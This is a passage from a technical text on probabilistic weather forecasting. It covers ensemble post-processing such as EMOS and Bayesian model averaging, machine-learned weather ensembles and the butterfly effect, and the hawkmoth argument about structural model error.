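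Tropical cyclones show a different pattern over lead time, with spread generally growing more slowly than error, especially at long lead times. *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction* (2026) measured error as the distance between the ensemble-mean position and the real storm. From the start of the forecast to six days ahead, the average error grew from 26 to 684 km for the US ensemble, from 38 to 768 km for the Met Office's and from 33 to 733 km for ECMWF's. ECMWF's spread stayed fairly close to its error through much of the short and medium range, while the other two ensembles' spread fell short of their error sooner. Haiden and colleagues found ECMWF's cyclone positions slightly underdispersed for some years and slightly overdispersed in the most recent season, but a change of that size may be chance because a single season contains few storms.

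Beyond two weeks, changes in spread are smaller and harder to verify. *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* (Rupp, Spaeth and Birner, 2026) proposes using a slope to measure how closely error follows spread. Forecasters could then tell whether a narrower ensemble three weeks ahead signals a more predictable period.

### Ensemble model output statistics

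Once an archive shows how the spread relates to the error, forecasters can use it to correct the next forecast. Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues introduced ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, in 2005. For temperature it replaces the members with a bell curve that has

mean = a + b × ensemble mean
variance = c + d × ensemble variance

The numbers a and b correct the forecast's centre, as in ordinary model output statistics, and c and d correct its width. Forecasters choose all four to minimise the average CRPS over past forecasts, using the closed-form expression for the CRPS of a bell curve.

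Suppose the grower's ensemble has a mean of 1.5 °C and a spread of 1.5 °C. Freezing is one standard deviation below the mean, so the raw chance of frost is 16%. If the archive gives a = 0, b = 1, c = 0.8 and d = 1.2, the corrected variance is 0.8 + 1.2 × 2.25, or 3.5. The standard deviation is then 1.87 °C, and the chance of frost rises to 21%. With these numbers, the actual temperature would fall outside the raw 50-member ensemble on about 9% of such nights, against 3.9% for a perfect ensemble.

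| Ensemble spread (°C) | Raw chance of frost | Corrected standard deviation (°C) | Corrected chance of frost | Share of variance from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.3% | 1.21 | 11% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 1.87 | 21% | 23% |
| 3.0 | 31% | 3.41 | 33% | 7% |

The ensemble mean is 1.5 °C in every row. The correction matters most on the quiet night in the top row, when the grower with a 10% threshold would protect the orchard under the corrected forecast but not under the raw one. The constant c sets a minimum width for the corrected forecast, to account for errors that persist even when the members agree. In this example, c is about as large as the variance from the thermometer and the valley.

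Correcting the centre can matter as much as correcting the width. If the members have run 0.5 °C too warm, a is −0.5 and the chance of frost on the middle night rises from 21% to 30%. If spread and error are unrelated in the archive, the fitted d is near zero, and EMOS reduces to dressing the ensemble mean with past errors.

EMOS produces a separate distribution for each place and time, so the corrected forecasts no longer show how likely two orchards are to freeze together. One way to keep that information is to adjust the members themselves, shifting the ensemble mean and scaling each member's distance from it, so that every member remains a complete scenario. In *Xaurora* (2026), a correction that rescaled the members of a machine-learned ensemble improved the CRPS for temperature near the ground by up to 15%, with the largest gains at short lead times, even though the corrected maps looked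 almost identical to the originals.

### Bayesian model averaging and isotonic regression

A bell curve has only one peak, so it is a poor fit for nights with two likely outcomes. Suppose half of the members keep a cloud layer and give 4 °C, while the other half lose it and give −1 °C. The mean is again 1.5 °C and the spread is 2.5 °C. EMOS with the same four numbers gives a 30% chance of frost, although half of the members are below freezing.

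Bayesian model averaging keeps both groups. It dresses each member, after correcting its bias, with its own distribution and then takes a weighted average:

p(y) = Σ wₖ g(y | xₖ)

Here g is the distribution around member xₖ, and the weights wₖ add up to 1 and reflect each member's past performance. Perturbed members from one model are interchangeable and get equal weights. With bell curves of standard deviation 1.12 °C around the members in the cloud example, the chance of frost is 41%. On the ordinary night with a spread of 1.5 °C, the total variance is 2.25 from the members plus 1.25 from the bell curves, or 3.5, which makes the chance about 21%, as with EMOS. The method can always widen the forecast distribution, but it cannot narrow an ensemble with too much spread unless the bias correction also draws the members together.

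Isotonic regression doesn't require choosing a shape for the forecast distribution, just as with a single run, but it needs a rule for when one ensemble forecast is lower than another. One rule is to sort each ensemble's members and count an ensemble as lower if its coldest member is no warmer than the other's coldest, its next coldest no warmer than the other's next coldest, and so on. If neither ensemble is lower by this rule, the method places no direct constraint on that pair.

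Henzi and colleagues compared these methods for daily rainfall at the airports of Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, one to five days ahead. They used a version of each method that allows for dry days and tested the forecasts on data from 2015 and 2016. The raw ECMWF ensemble was underdispersed. It also forecast completely dry days much less often than they occurred at the gauges, because rain is more likely to fall somewhere in a grid square than at one point in it.

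All the corrections gave reliable probabilities of rain. A form of logistic regression whose width depends on the spread had the best CRPS overall. Isotonic regression came close and beat Bayesian model averaging in many cases. For the probability of any rain, isotonic regression tended to do better than EMOS, but it needed a longer archive. EMOS and Bayesian model averaging did about as well as they could with the latest 720 days, while isotonic regression used all the available data, which was 2,500 to 3,000 days at three of the airports.

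How much correction helps depends on the place and the lead time. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) compared raw and corrected wind forecasts from Germany's regional ensemble at 169 stations. The raw forecasts had an average CRPS of 1.12 m/s. The best correction improved the score by up to about 60% at some of the stations with the worst raw forecasts, and by much less elsewhere. EMOS, one of the simplest methods compared, clearly improved the forecasts. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) found larger gains at short lead times for an ensemble that was biased and too narrow. This fits the observation-error calculation, because local differences make up a larger part of the total error at short lead times.

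### How much of the probability comes from the ensemble

The last column of the frost table shows that more than half of the variance on the quiet night comes from the constant c, which reflects only past errors, while 93% on the unsettled night depends on the spread of the members. That spread is scaled by d, which also comes from the archive, so a corrected ensemble forecast is a statistical forecast that uses the members as predictors. Compared with a dressed run, it has a better centre, because the members are averaged, and its width changes with the day.

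Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, offer a way to separate the two contributions:

average CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when isotonic regression recalibrates the forecasts, and discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the long-run distribution. Forecasters can use an archive of past errors to correct miscalibration, but discrimination has to come from information in the forecasts themselves.

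For the same four airports, Arnold and colleagues found that the raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Correcting it with the archive improved the total score considerably. Bayesian model averaging and isotonic regression were better calibrated but lost more discrimination than EMOS and the logistic regression, which assume a fixed shape.

The spread may contribute less than the centre. Henzi and colleagues made isotonic forecasts without using the ensemble's spread, and these came close to the best method that did use it. They suspect that the omission hurt their forecasts of rainfall amounts, but not of whether it would rain. The result is less surprising for rain than it would be for temperature, because the uncertainty in rainfall grows with the expected amount, so the centre already provides much of the information about the width.

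An average score can also understate the spread's value to some users. If the three nights in the frost table are equally common and the corrected probabilities are right, a forecaster who always gave the overall 22% chance of frost would have a CRPS only 4% worse than one who knew which kind of night it was. A grower whose protection costs 250 would never use it with the constant forecast and would lose 217 a night on average. With the three separate probabilities, the grower would use protection only on the unsettled night and lose an average of 190, or 12% less.

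Like the dressing of a single run, the correction to an ensemble goes out of date when the model changes. Suppose an upgrade like ECMWF's of November 2024 raises the spread on the grower's ordinary night from 1.5 °C to the correct 1.87 °C. The old values of c and d would widen it again, to 2.24 °C, and give a 25% chance of frost when it should be 21%.

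## Ensembles from machine-learned weather models

A machine-learned weather model is trained on an archive to produce the entire forecast, whereas EMOS uses an archive only to fit four numbers that adjust a physics-based ensemble. The training archive is usually ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather of past decades from historical observations and one fixed version of its own model.

The forecasting model is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters θ (about 260 million in Pangu-Weather, one of the first successful examples). It turns the state of the atmosphere into the state one step later, where the step Δt is often 6 to 24 hours:

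X(t + Δt) = N(X(t); θ)

During training, a computer feeds the network a state from the archive, compares the output with the state that followed, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this hundreds of thousands of times. To forecast further ahead, the network runs again on its own output, so a ten-day forecast takes ten runs of a 24-hour network. *Pangu-Weather* (2022) reports forecasts more than 10,000 times faster than those of ECMWF's operational model. Most of these networks still need a conventional analysis to start from.

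### Why training on squared error smooths the forecast

Developers trained the first generation of these networks to make the average squared error, or something close to it, as small as possible. Suppose that half of the nights in the archive that began like tonight kept a cloud layer and reached 4 °C, while the other half lost it and fell to −1 °C. A forecast of 4 °C has a squared error of 0 or 25, which averages 12.5. A forecast of 1.5 °C always has a squared error of 6.25, and no other number does better on average. The network therefore learns to forecast 1.5 °C, which did not occur on any of those nights. (Pangu-Weather minimises the absolute error, which favours the median and also smooths.)

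The same thing happens to maps. A sharp storm forecast in the wrong place is penalised both for missing the real storm and for predicting one where there was none, so a faint storm spread over all the likely places scores better. This blurring increases with lead time and distorts quantities calculated from the forecast. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the west or from the east, the average wind is zero, although the speed is 10 m/s either way. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that, for this reason, GraphCast, a deterministic network from Google DeepMind, forecast wind speeds that were much too low.

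The output of such a network is therefore closer to an ensemble mean than to an ensemble member. This is harmless if a forecaster dresses the output, and Biegert and colleagues found that dressed networks were more informative than dressed HRES forecasts even for extremes in most settings. But it is a problem when building an ensemble from such runs.

### Perturbing the start of a deterministic network

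The obvious way to get an ensemble is to run the network from many perturbed starting states. *Pangu-Weather* did this in 2022. It left the parameters unchanged because the network has hundreds of millions of them and, unlike the constants in a cloud formula, they have no separate physical meaning.

Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, compared three kinds of perturbation for Pangu-Weather, using 50 members and a year of daily forecasts for Europe. The first was independent random noise at every grid point, and the second was the set of starting states from ECMWF's own ensemble. For the third, they took the difference between the weather on two random dates from the same month in different years, scaled it down, and added it to the analysis. They also made probability forecasts from the single Pangu-Weather run, using EasyUQ and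 a neural network that predicts a bell curve, both fitted on the four preceding years. The table gives the average CRPS for temperature at a height of about 1.5 km.

| Forecast | 6–48 hours | 2–5 days | 5 days and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, uncorrected | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Pangu-Weather, random noise | 0.57 | 1.09 | 2.01 |
| Pangu-Weather, ECMWF's starting states | 0.81 | 1.38 | 2.04 |
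| Pangu-Weather, differences between past dates | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Pangu-Weather dressed with EasyUQ | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1.55 |
| Pangu-Weather dressed with a neural network | 0.41 | 0.79 | 1.48 |

All three perturbed ensembles had too little spread for temperature. The ensemble run from ECMWF's starting states did worst, even though those states are the most carefully designed. Its spread shrank during the first day, and the states differ systematically from ERA5, the dataset Pangu-Weather was trained on and the team used as the truth. The perturbations based on differences between past dates are larger in scale, so they grew sooner.

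The dressed network matched the ECMWF ensemble for two days and then fell behind, much as a dressed physics-based run does. But near the ground it was clearly ahead for up to five days. Part of that lead probably comes from using ERA5 as the truth and from not correcting the ECMWF ensemble.

Perturbing the starting state of a deterministic network should generally produce an ensemble with too little spread, because it captures only the errors that grow from that state, not those from the clouds and turbulence that the network averages over. Physics-based ensembles add random terms to represent such errors, but a deterministic network has none.

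Price and colleagues ran GraphCast from perturbed states and had to add extra perturbations of their own to get a reasonable spread. The ensemble was still overconfident, and it beat ECMWF's on only 27% of the quantities and lead times tested. Some teams trained several deterministic networks separately and pooled their forecasts, but Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS-CRPS* that these ensembles also tend to have too little spread.

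### Perturbations a thousand times smaller

In a physics-based model, very small errors grow faster than large ones, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather behaves this way. They added five of ECMWF's estimates of the error in the analysis for 26 June 2021 to the starting state, first at full size and then at a thousandth of that size. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. Each experiment used 16 core hours with Pangu-Weather and 1.3 million with ICON on its 2.5 km grid.

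With full-size perturbations, the two models roughly agreed. After three days, the variance of the upper-level wind among Pangu-Weather's members was about half that among ICON's. With the tiny perturbations, ICON's variance rose sharply within hours, while Pangu-Weather's grew about threefold in three days, hardly faster than with the full-size ones. It ended the three days five orders of magnitude below ICON's, so its spread in metres per second was about 300 times too small.

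In the follow-up *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six machine-learned models of different designs from the same date. Two, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, showed no fast growth. The other four showed some, but most of it came from rounding error. Graphics processors do these calculations with reduced precision, and the resulting errors can be larger than the perturbations. On ordinary processors, the fast growth vanished in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and weakened in GraphCast. None of the models placed the early growth in areas of heavy rain, where ICON placed it.

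In the models without rounding noise, errors of all sizes grew at the same rate. As in the one-variable model, this implies that better observations could extend forecasts without limit. ICON reached a limit of 12 to 13 days by the measure Selz and Craig used.

This probably matters little for most current forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that the fast growth would dominate only if errors in the analysis fell to about a tenth of their present size. At present sizes, the networks amplify errors about as quickly as ICON does. Possible exceptions are rare situations in which storms strongly disturb the larger flow, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone moving into the middle latitudes.

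### Why the fast growth is missing

Selz and Craig attribute this to the training data. The analyses contain errors a thousand times larger than the perturbations Selz and Craig used, so the data hold no information about the effects of such small differences. A network trained on them performs best when it gives two nearly identical states nearly the same average forecast.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but for what it leaves out. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km, and networks are typically trained on only some of its variables, sampled every 6 or 24 hours. The small, fast motions through which tiny errors would grow are mostly absent. A network can still learn the average effect of these motions on the larger flow, without the errors they would add to it. On this account, the networks forecast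 well partly because they lack this fast error growth.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally use the 24-hour network as much as possible and the others to fill the gaps, but the team ran each network alone, without retraining. They counted a forecast as skilful until the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from the normal height of the 500 hPa surface fell to 0.6.

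With the 24-hour network, small perturbations grew slowly, at a rate independent of their size, and forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. With the hourly network, small perturbations grew fast, and the smaller they were, the faster they grew. The growth began at the smallest scales and spread to larger ones, as in a physics-based model, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days.

This alone is weak evidence for the explanation. An hourly network takes 24 steps a day and adds some error at each, so its forecasts could get worse from this alone. Some of the growth was also unphysical. At the smallest scales, the spread exceeded what the variability in ERA5 allows, and it did not always occur where it rained. The team left out latitudes beyond 60° because the hourly network can become unstable there. They ruled out rounding error, since runs with no perturbation stayed identical. They describe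 the growth as "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

Their experiment with the Lorenz '96 system, the ring of slow and fast variables that Kühbacher and colleagues used to study random terms, is cleaner. The system's equations are known exactly, so the team could choose what to leave out of the training data. They trained six forecasting networks with the same design and squared-error target, three on only the slow variables and three on all the variables, at intervals of one, five or ten steps of the numerical solver.

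The network given the slow variables at ten-step intervals, the setup closest to that of a weather network, forecast them accurately but showed no fast error growth. Small errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in this network than in the true equations. The network given all the variables at every step came close to the true error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

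The network with only the slow variables mostly behaved like a weather network even when its steps were as short as the solver's, so taking more steps does not by itself produce the fast growth. The network with complete data did have fast growth even though it was trained on squared error, so averaging cannot be the main reason weather networks lack it. Errors in the analysis are not a necessary cause either, because the Lorenz data contain none. However, ERA5 is incomplete and also contains analysis errors, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes there.

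The same team trained networks to run the weather backwards. Their ERA5 network predicted the past skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. This should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and in reverse they amplify every small error until the calculation blows up. The Lorenz networks lost this ability when the team gave them complete data.

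If these results carry over to the atmosphere, a deterministic network that amplified tiny errors correctly would also make worse forecasts. An alternative is to leave out the small scales and represent their effects randomly, as the random terms in physics-based ensembles do.

### Networks that produce a distribution

The second generation of models takes a random input, and developers train the networks so that different inputs give different plausible futures.

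GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, it starts with a map of pure noise and uses the two preceding states of the atmosphere to refine it, over many passes, into one possible state 12 hours later. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, which takes about eight minutes. Repeating the process with different noise produces another ensemble member.

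Developers train the refining network by adding noise to real states and having it estimate the originals, to minimize the squared error. The network can still produce individual outcomes instead of their average because it refines each candidate in several passes. In the cloud example, tonight's minimum will be either 4 °C or −1 °C, with equal chances. Suppose the current candidate is 3 °C. If its noise has a standard deviation of 10 °C, the candidate gives almost no information about the original, and the best estimate is 1.6 °C, close to the average. At 2 °C of noise, the candidate is much more likely to have come from 4 °C, and the best estimate is 3.3 °C. At 0.5 °C, it is 4.0 °C. Each pass moves the candidate only part of the way to the estimate, so it settles on one outcome as the noise falls. A different draw of noise would have led to −1 °C, and over many draws half of the members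 end at each value.

ECMWF chose a different approach for AIFS-CRPS, the model behind its operational machine-learned ensemble, AIFS-ENS. Lang and colleagues trained it directly on a version of the fair CRPS. For each date in the archive, they ran two or four copies of the network from the same analysis with different random numbers, scored the results against the state that followed, and adjusted the parameters. The fair score is lower, and therefore better, when members are closer to the outcome and when they are farther apart from each other. Suppose that on nights like tonight the outcome scatters around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If two members always equal the forecast, the score averages 1.60 °C. If they scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the score averages 1.22 °C. At 2 °C it averages 1.13 °C, and at 3 °C it rises to 1.18 °C. The correct spread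 gives the best average score, even though each night provides only one outcome and two members.

Lang and colleagues used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. In a two-member ensemble, the fair score is zero whenever one member equals the outcome, however far off the other is. Low-precision arithmetic makes such cases more likely.

NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves the equations for large-scale motion, G(X), and replaces the parametrisation P with a neural network. Its ensemble version receives random fields whose correlations in space and time it learns during training. FourCastNet 3, which is entirely a neural network, uses random fields with fixed correlations. Both are trained on the CRPS for each grid point and for the wave patterns that make up the map.

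The second part of that target scores wave patterns, and these scores depend on how neighbouring places vary together, which the first part does not measure. If each of the grower's two orchards has a 23% chance of frost, the CRPS at each orchard is the same whether they freeze together or never do. AIFS-CRPS has no wave-pattern term, yet its maps stay realistically detailed for ten days, probably because one network produces the whole map at once.

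### What these networks share with dressing

All these models learn their spread from pairs of a starting state and the weather that followed, much as EasyUQ does. Developers don't have to estimate the analysis error or supply a theory of how it grows. The archive contains the combined result of every source of forecast error, and training matches the spread to it. The CRPS is also the score that EMOS and isotonic regression minimise.

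Dressing uses only the run's forecast of 1.5 °C at the orchard. A network starts from the state of the whole atmosphere, so it can give a narrow distribution under a settled high and a wide one ahead of a front. Each member is also a complete scenario, as in a physics-based ensemble, so the grower can count the members in which both orchards freeze.

Most of these ensembles also start from perturbed states when run operationally. AIFS-ENS uses the same 50 perturbed analyses as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, including the singular-vector perturbations, so it depends on that system every day.

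### Comparisons with physics-based ensembles

Price and colleagues compared 50-member GenCast forecasts for 2019 with the ECMWF ensemble on 1,320 combinations of quantity, height and lead time. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4% of them. Its gains for surface variables were often largest at lead times of up to three to five days, and its spread matched its error about as well as ECMWF's did or better. Each system was scored against the analysis it started from, which makes the comparison fairer. But treating a single analysis as the truth favours, in the first hours, ensembles with too little spread, because the score does not account for errors in that analysis.

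AIFS-CRPS beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most quantities and lead times in the medium range. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that its model is more accurate than leading conventional ensembles, about as accurate as the best diffusion models, and 8 to 60 times faster at producing forecasts. The model's forecasts also remained well calibrated and realistically detailed for up to 60 days.

Machine-learned ensembles have a smaller advantage at longer lead times. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) is an experimental machine-learned model for forecasts of up to six weeks. It matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble from week two to week six and has smaller biases. ECMWF held out five years of data, 2007 to 2011, for testing because much of the skill at this range comes from events that happen only a few times a year.

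### Record-breaking heat

Machine-learned models may forecast record heat poorly because the archive they learn from contains no events as extreme. Earlier studies found that these models underestimated records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that those studies mostly compared unlike forecasts, setting deterministic networks, which forecast an average, against HRES, which is one physical scenario. When a record was broken, HRES was above the mean of its own ensemble more than 80% of the time. This makes HRES look good on those days, but the comparison leaves out the days when it forecast a record that did not occur.

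Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensemble forecasts of temperature near the ground over all land areas in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded every ERA5 value for the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. They tested the operational version of GenCast and WeatherNext 2, a CRPS-trained model that Google DeepMind introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). They also corrected the ECMWF ensemble with EMOS, since weather services rarely issue raw output. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

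| Forecast | CRPS gain over raw ECMWF, 3 days | Brier score gain for records, 3 days | Records above every member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | – | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF ensemble with EMOS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, operational | 17% | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The raw ECMWF ensemble predicted too few records. EMOS predicted too many, because its bell curve put too much probability in the upper tail. Both networks predicted close to the right number. In London on 19 July 2022, the observed temperature was above every member of the ECMWF ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while the networks, GenCast especially, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

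These scores use ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, and the ranking depends on that choice. The analysis had 795,818 records in 2022 and ERA5 had 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the operational networks lost most of their advantage, and the ECMWF ensemble forecast records better at some lead times. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 did relatively better against ERA5. Each network seems to have learned the peculiarities of its training data.

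Weather stations offer a more independent test because neither network trained directly on their observations. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than those in the table but in the same direction.

This is good evidence that machine-learned ensembles can put sensible probabilities on local heat records. But it covers one quantity in one year, and the ECMWF ensemble has had a finer grid since 2023. Temperature also varies smoothly and has plentiful data, so it is easier to learn than extreme rain. The network may also have learned from similar heat elsewhere, so a record at one place is not necessarily new to it.

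### Calibrated spread without realistic growth

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined whether a network with well-calibrated spread also amplifies errors as the atmosphere does. They measured how the variance of the wind among members was distributed over wavelengths in 50-member forecasts from GenCast, AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, and compared the results with those from the ECMWF ensemble over five days.

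In all four models, the peak of the spread moved towards larger scales with time, as expected. At wavelengths of about 4,000 km and more, the models that began with less spread than the ECMWF ensemble caught up within about 12 hours. At wavelengths of about 400 km, however, NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of ECMWF's variance. That variance should have grown rapidly, but it fell for some hours and then levelled off too low. The other three models had about the right variance at this scale from their first output.

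Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth at small scales. Their comparison supports this best for NeuralGCM. The ECMWF ensemble shows no growth at 400 km, because its starting perturbations already fill that scale, so the other three models had no growth to reproduce there. Their noise supplied the spread directly. Another warning sign is that the wind's energy piled up at small scales in GenCast and AIFS-ENS, possibly because their noise is independent from point to point. In the ECMWF ensemble, this energy moves from small scales to larger ones.

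All of these results come from one start date, 26 June 2021. Chen and colleagues chose it, as Selz and Craig had, because there were strong thunderstorms over North America. A single date can show that a fault exists but not how common it is.

An ensemble can be well calibrated even if its spread grows unrealistically. Calibration requires that the spread three days ahead match the errors of past forecasts from similar states, and a network can learn this without reproducing how the spread grows up to that point. The grower's decision tonight depends only on whether the spread three days ahead matches those errors.

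How a model produces its spread begins to matter when conditions depart from the archive. In the earlier example, small errors double every two days and the grower's chance of frost four days ahead is 23%. If new satellites halve the analysis error, a physics-based ensemble with correspondingly smaller perturbations gives 7%. A network that gets its spread from noise fitted to the old errors still gives 23% until its developers retrain it. One that gets part of its spread from perturbed starting states, like AIFS-ENS, would give a probability between the two.

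The same goes for questions about the atmosphere itself, such as how much further ahead we could forecast with perfect observations. A physics-based model can at least be used to study these, while results from the deterministic networks without rounding noise implied that there is no limit to how far ahead we could forecast. Rare days when storms disturb the larger flow could also be a problem for daily forecasts, and scores averaged over a year would hardly reveal it. A better test would group the forecasts by the amount of thunderstorm activity at the start and compare spread with error in each group.

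## What ensemble frequencies mean when every model is imperfect

If 15 of an ensemble's 50 members have rain tomorrow, 30% is the share of model runs with rain. Forecasters can justify turning that share into a chance of rain in two ways. They can check how often it rained after similar forecasts and correct the figure, which works even if the model is flawed. Or they can argue that the model resembles the atmosphere so closely that the frequency among the runs is also the real chance. Weather centres mostly use the first approach, but anyone forecasting the climate of 2100 has to use the second because there is no record of similar forecasts to check yet.

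### When the count is the chance

The argument holds fully only if the model is perfect and the starting distribution is correct. A 30% chance of rain then means that 30% of the states that fit the observations, weighted by how well they fit, lead to rain. A 50-member ensemble estimates that share with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

Smith calls a forecast "accountable" if its only flaw is the finite number of ensemble members. He took the word from the philosopher Karl Popper, who called a model accountable if it correctly specified how accurate the measurements had to be for a forecast of a given accuracy.

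### A model with no correct settings

Smith uses the term model inadequacy for the error that remains after modellers have found the best possible settings. It is a deeper problem than a wrong parameter value, because no right value exists. A small example comes from Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. A pond holds a population of fish, and x is its density as a fraction of the maximum. The model is the one-variable rule used earlier to show how small errors grow, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x) each week. The true rule is slightly different, and simplifies to

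x(1 − x) × [3.92 + 0.32x(1 − x)]

The true multiplier varies from 3.92 when the pond is nearly empty or full to 4 when it is half full, but the model uses a constant. Over one week, the results of the two rules differ by at most 0.005. Fitting the constant to a long record would give about 3.99 and reduce the largest one-week error to about 0.0035. More data would make the estimate of the constant more precise but would not remove the remaining error.

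Smith gives the example of the freezing point of water in a weather model. In a model with a one-millimetre grid, he would set it to 0 °C. With a 40 km grid, each temperature in the model is an average over a huge volume of air, and he sees no reason to prefer 0 °C to whichever value gives the best forecasts.

### Shadowing

Since no model is perfect, Smith asks how long a model can stay consistent with the observations. A model shadows the observations over a period if at least one of its runs stays within measurement error of them throughout. The test allows any starting state, so it separates errors in the model from errors in estimating that state.

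The next table applies the test to the pond. One model run starts from the true density of 0.2, and the other from 0.198074.

| Week | True density | Model from the true start | Model from 0.198074 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.289 | 0.272 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
| 5 | 0.660 | 0.585 | 0.660 |
| 6 | 0.896 | 0.971 | 0.897 |
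| 7 | 0.370 | 0.113 | 0.368 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

By week eight, the run from the true start is useless, while the run from a slightly wrong start has stayed within 0.002 of the truth. If the readings match the true densities but each could be off by 0.002, the model shadows them for all eight weeks. If each could be off by only 0.001, it fails after one week, because every start between 0.199 and 0.201 gives a density that is too high. How long a model can shadow the observations therefore depends on their accuracy as well as on the model.

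The table also shows why an inadequate model has no correct starting distribution. A sample from the real distribution of measurement errors would be centred near 0.2, but the best starting value for this model is elsewhere. Nobody could have known that value in week 0, because finding it required the density in week 8.

Smith cites a proof that, with an imperfect model, the set of model runs consistent with the data shrinks to nothing as observations accumulate. Adding random terms to the model does not guarantee a run that stays consistent with the data either. Some sequence of random numbers might reproduce any given record, so Smith counts a run as consistent only if its random numbers are reasonably probable under the scheme that produced them. He concludes that accountable forecasts may never be achievable, and that forecasters may need an alternative to the current idea of a probability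 forecast.

Forecasts can be valuable without being accountable. Smith describes a betting game on the temperature at Heathrow airport, in which a player spreads £100 a day over the possible temperatures in proportion to the forecast probabilities. The house sets the odds from its own probabilities. If the player gives the observed temperature 20% and the house gives it 10%, the player's £20 bet on that temperature pays £200. The player used the ECMWF ensemble, dressed with past errors, for a year from December 1999. Against a house that used 17 years of past temperatures, the player won almost £5,000 with three-day forecasts and about £1,000 with ten-day ones. Against a house that used a dressed high-resolution run, the player won over £2,000 at three days and over £5,000 at ten. These results come from one station in one year, and the dressing relied on a record of past errors, which a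 climate forecaster lacks.

### The hawkmoth argument

Frigg and colleagues use the pond to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its probability forecasts. They ran 1,024 starting values around a true start through both the true rule and the model, then counted how many runs fell in each of 32 equal ranges of density. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the model gave high probabilities to densities that did not occur and almost none to those that did.

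They repeated this from 2,048 random starting distributions and measured the gap with relative entropy,

S = Σ p_model ln(p_model / p_true)

where the sum runs over the 32 ranges. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and in this experiment it could not exceed about 10.4. The pair that hardly overlapped scored 8.23. At eight weeks the model's probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and almost half scored 7 or more.

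To show that smaller errors matter too, they imagined a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead, when the two distributions still look alike. If an event with model probability p occurs, the casino pays 1/p times the stake. Each of nine gamblers starts with £1,000 and always bets a tenth of their money on events in one band of probability, such as 1/16 to 1/8. The gamblers have no information that the casino lacks. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had increased their money at least tenfold and two were broke. In 2,048 repetitions, a casino with £1 million usually went bankrupt within a few rounds and never lasted beyond 40.

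Gamblers win so easily because a bet can lose only its stake, while a winning bet on an event the model underestimated pays far too much. If an event has a 4% chance and the model gives it 1%, each £1 bet on it at the model's odds returns £4 on average.

Following the physicist Erica Thompson, Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They consider it the worse problem because a probability distribution over starting states can handle errors in those states, but they see no comparable remedy for errors in the equations. In *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, Bradley, Frigg and colleagues likewise argue that initial-condition ensembles do not help with structural error.

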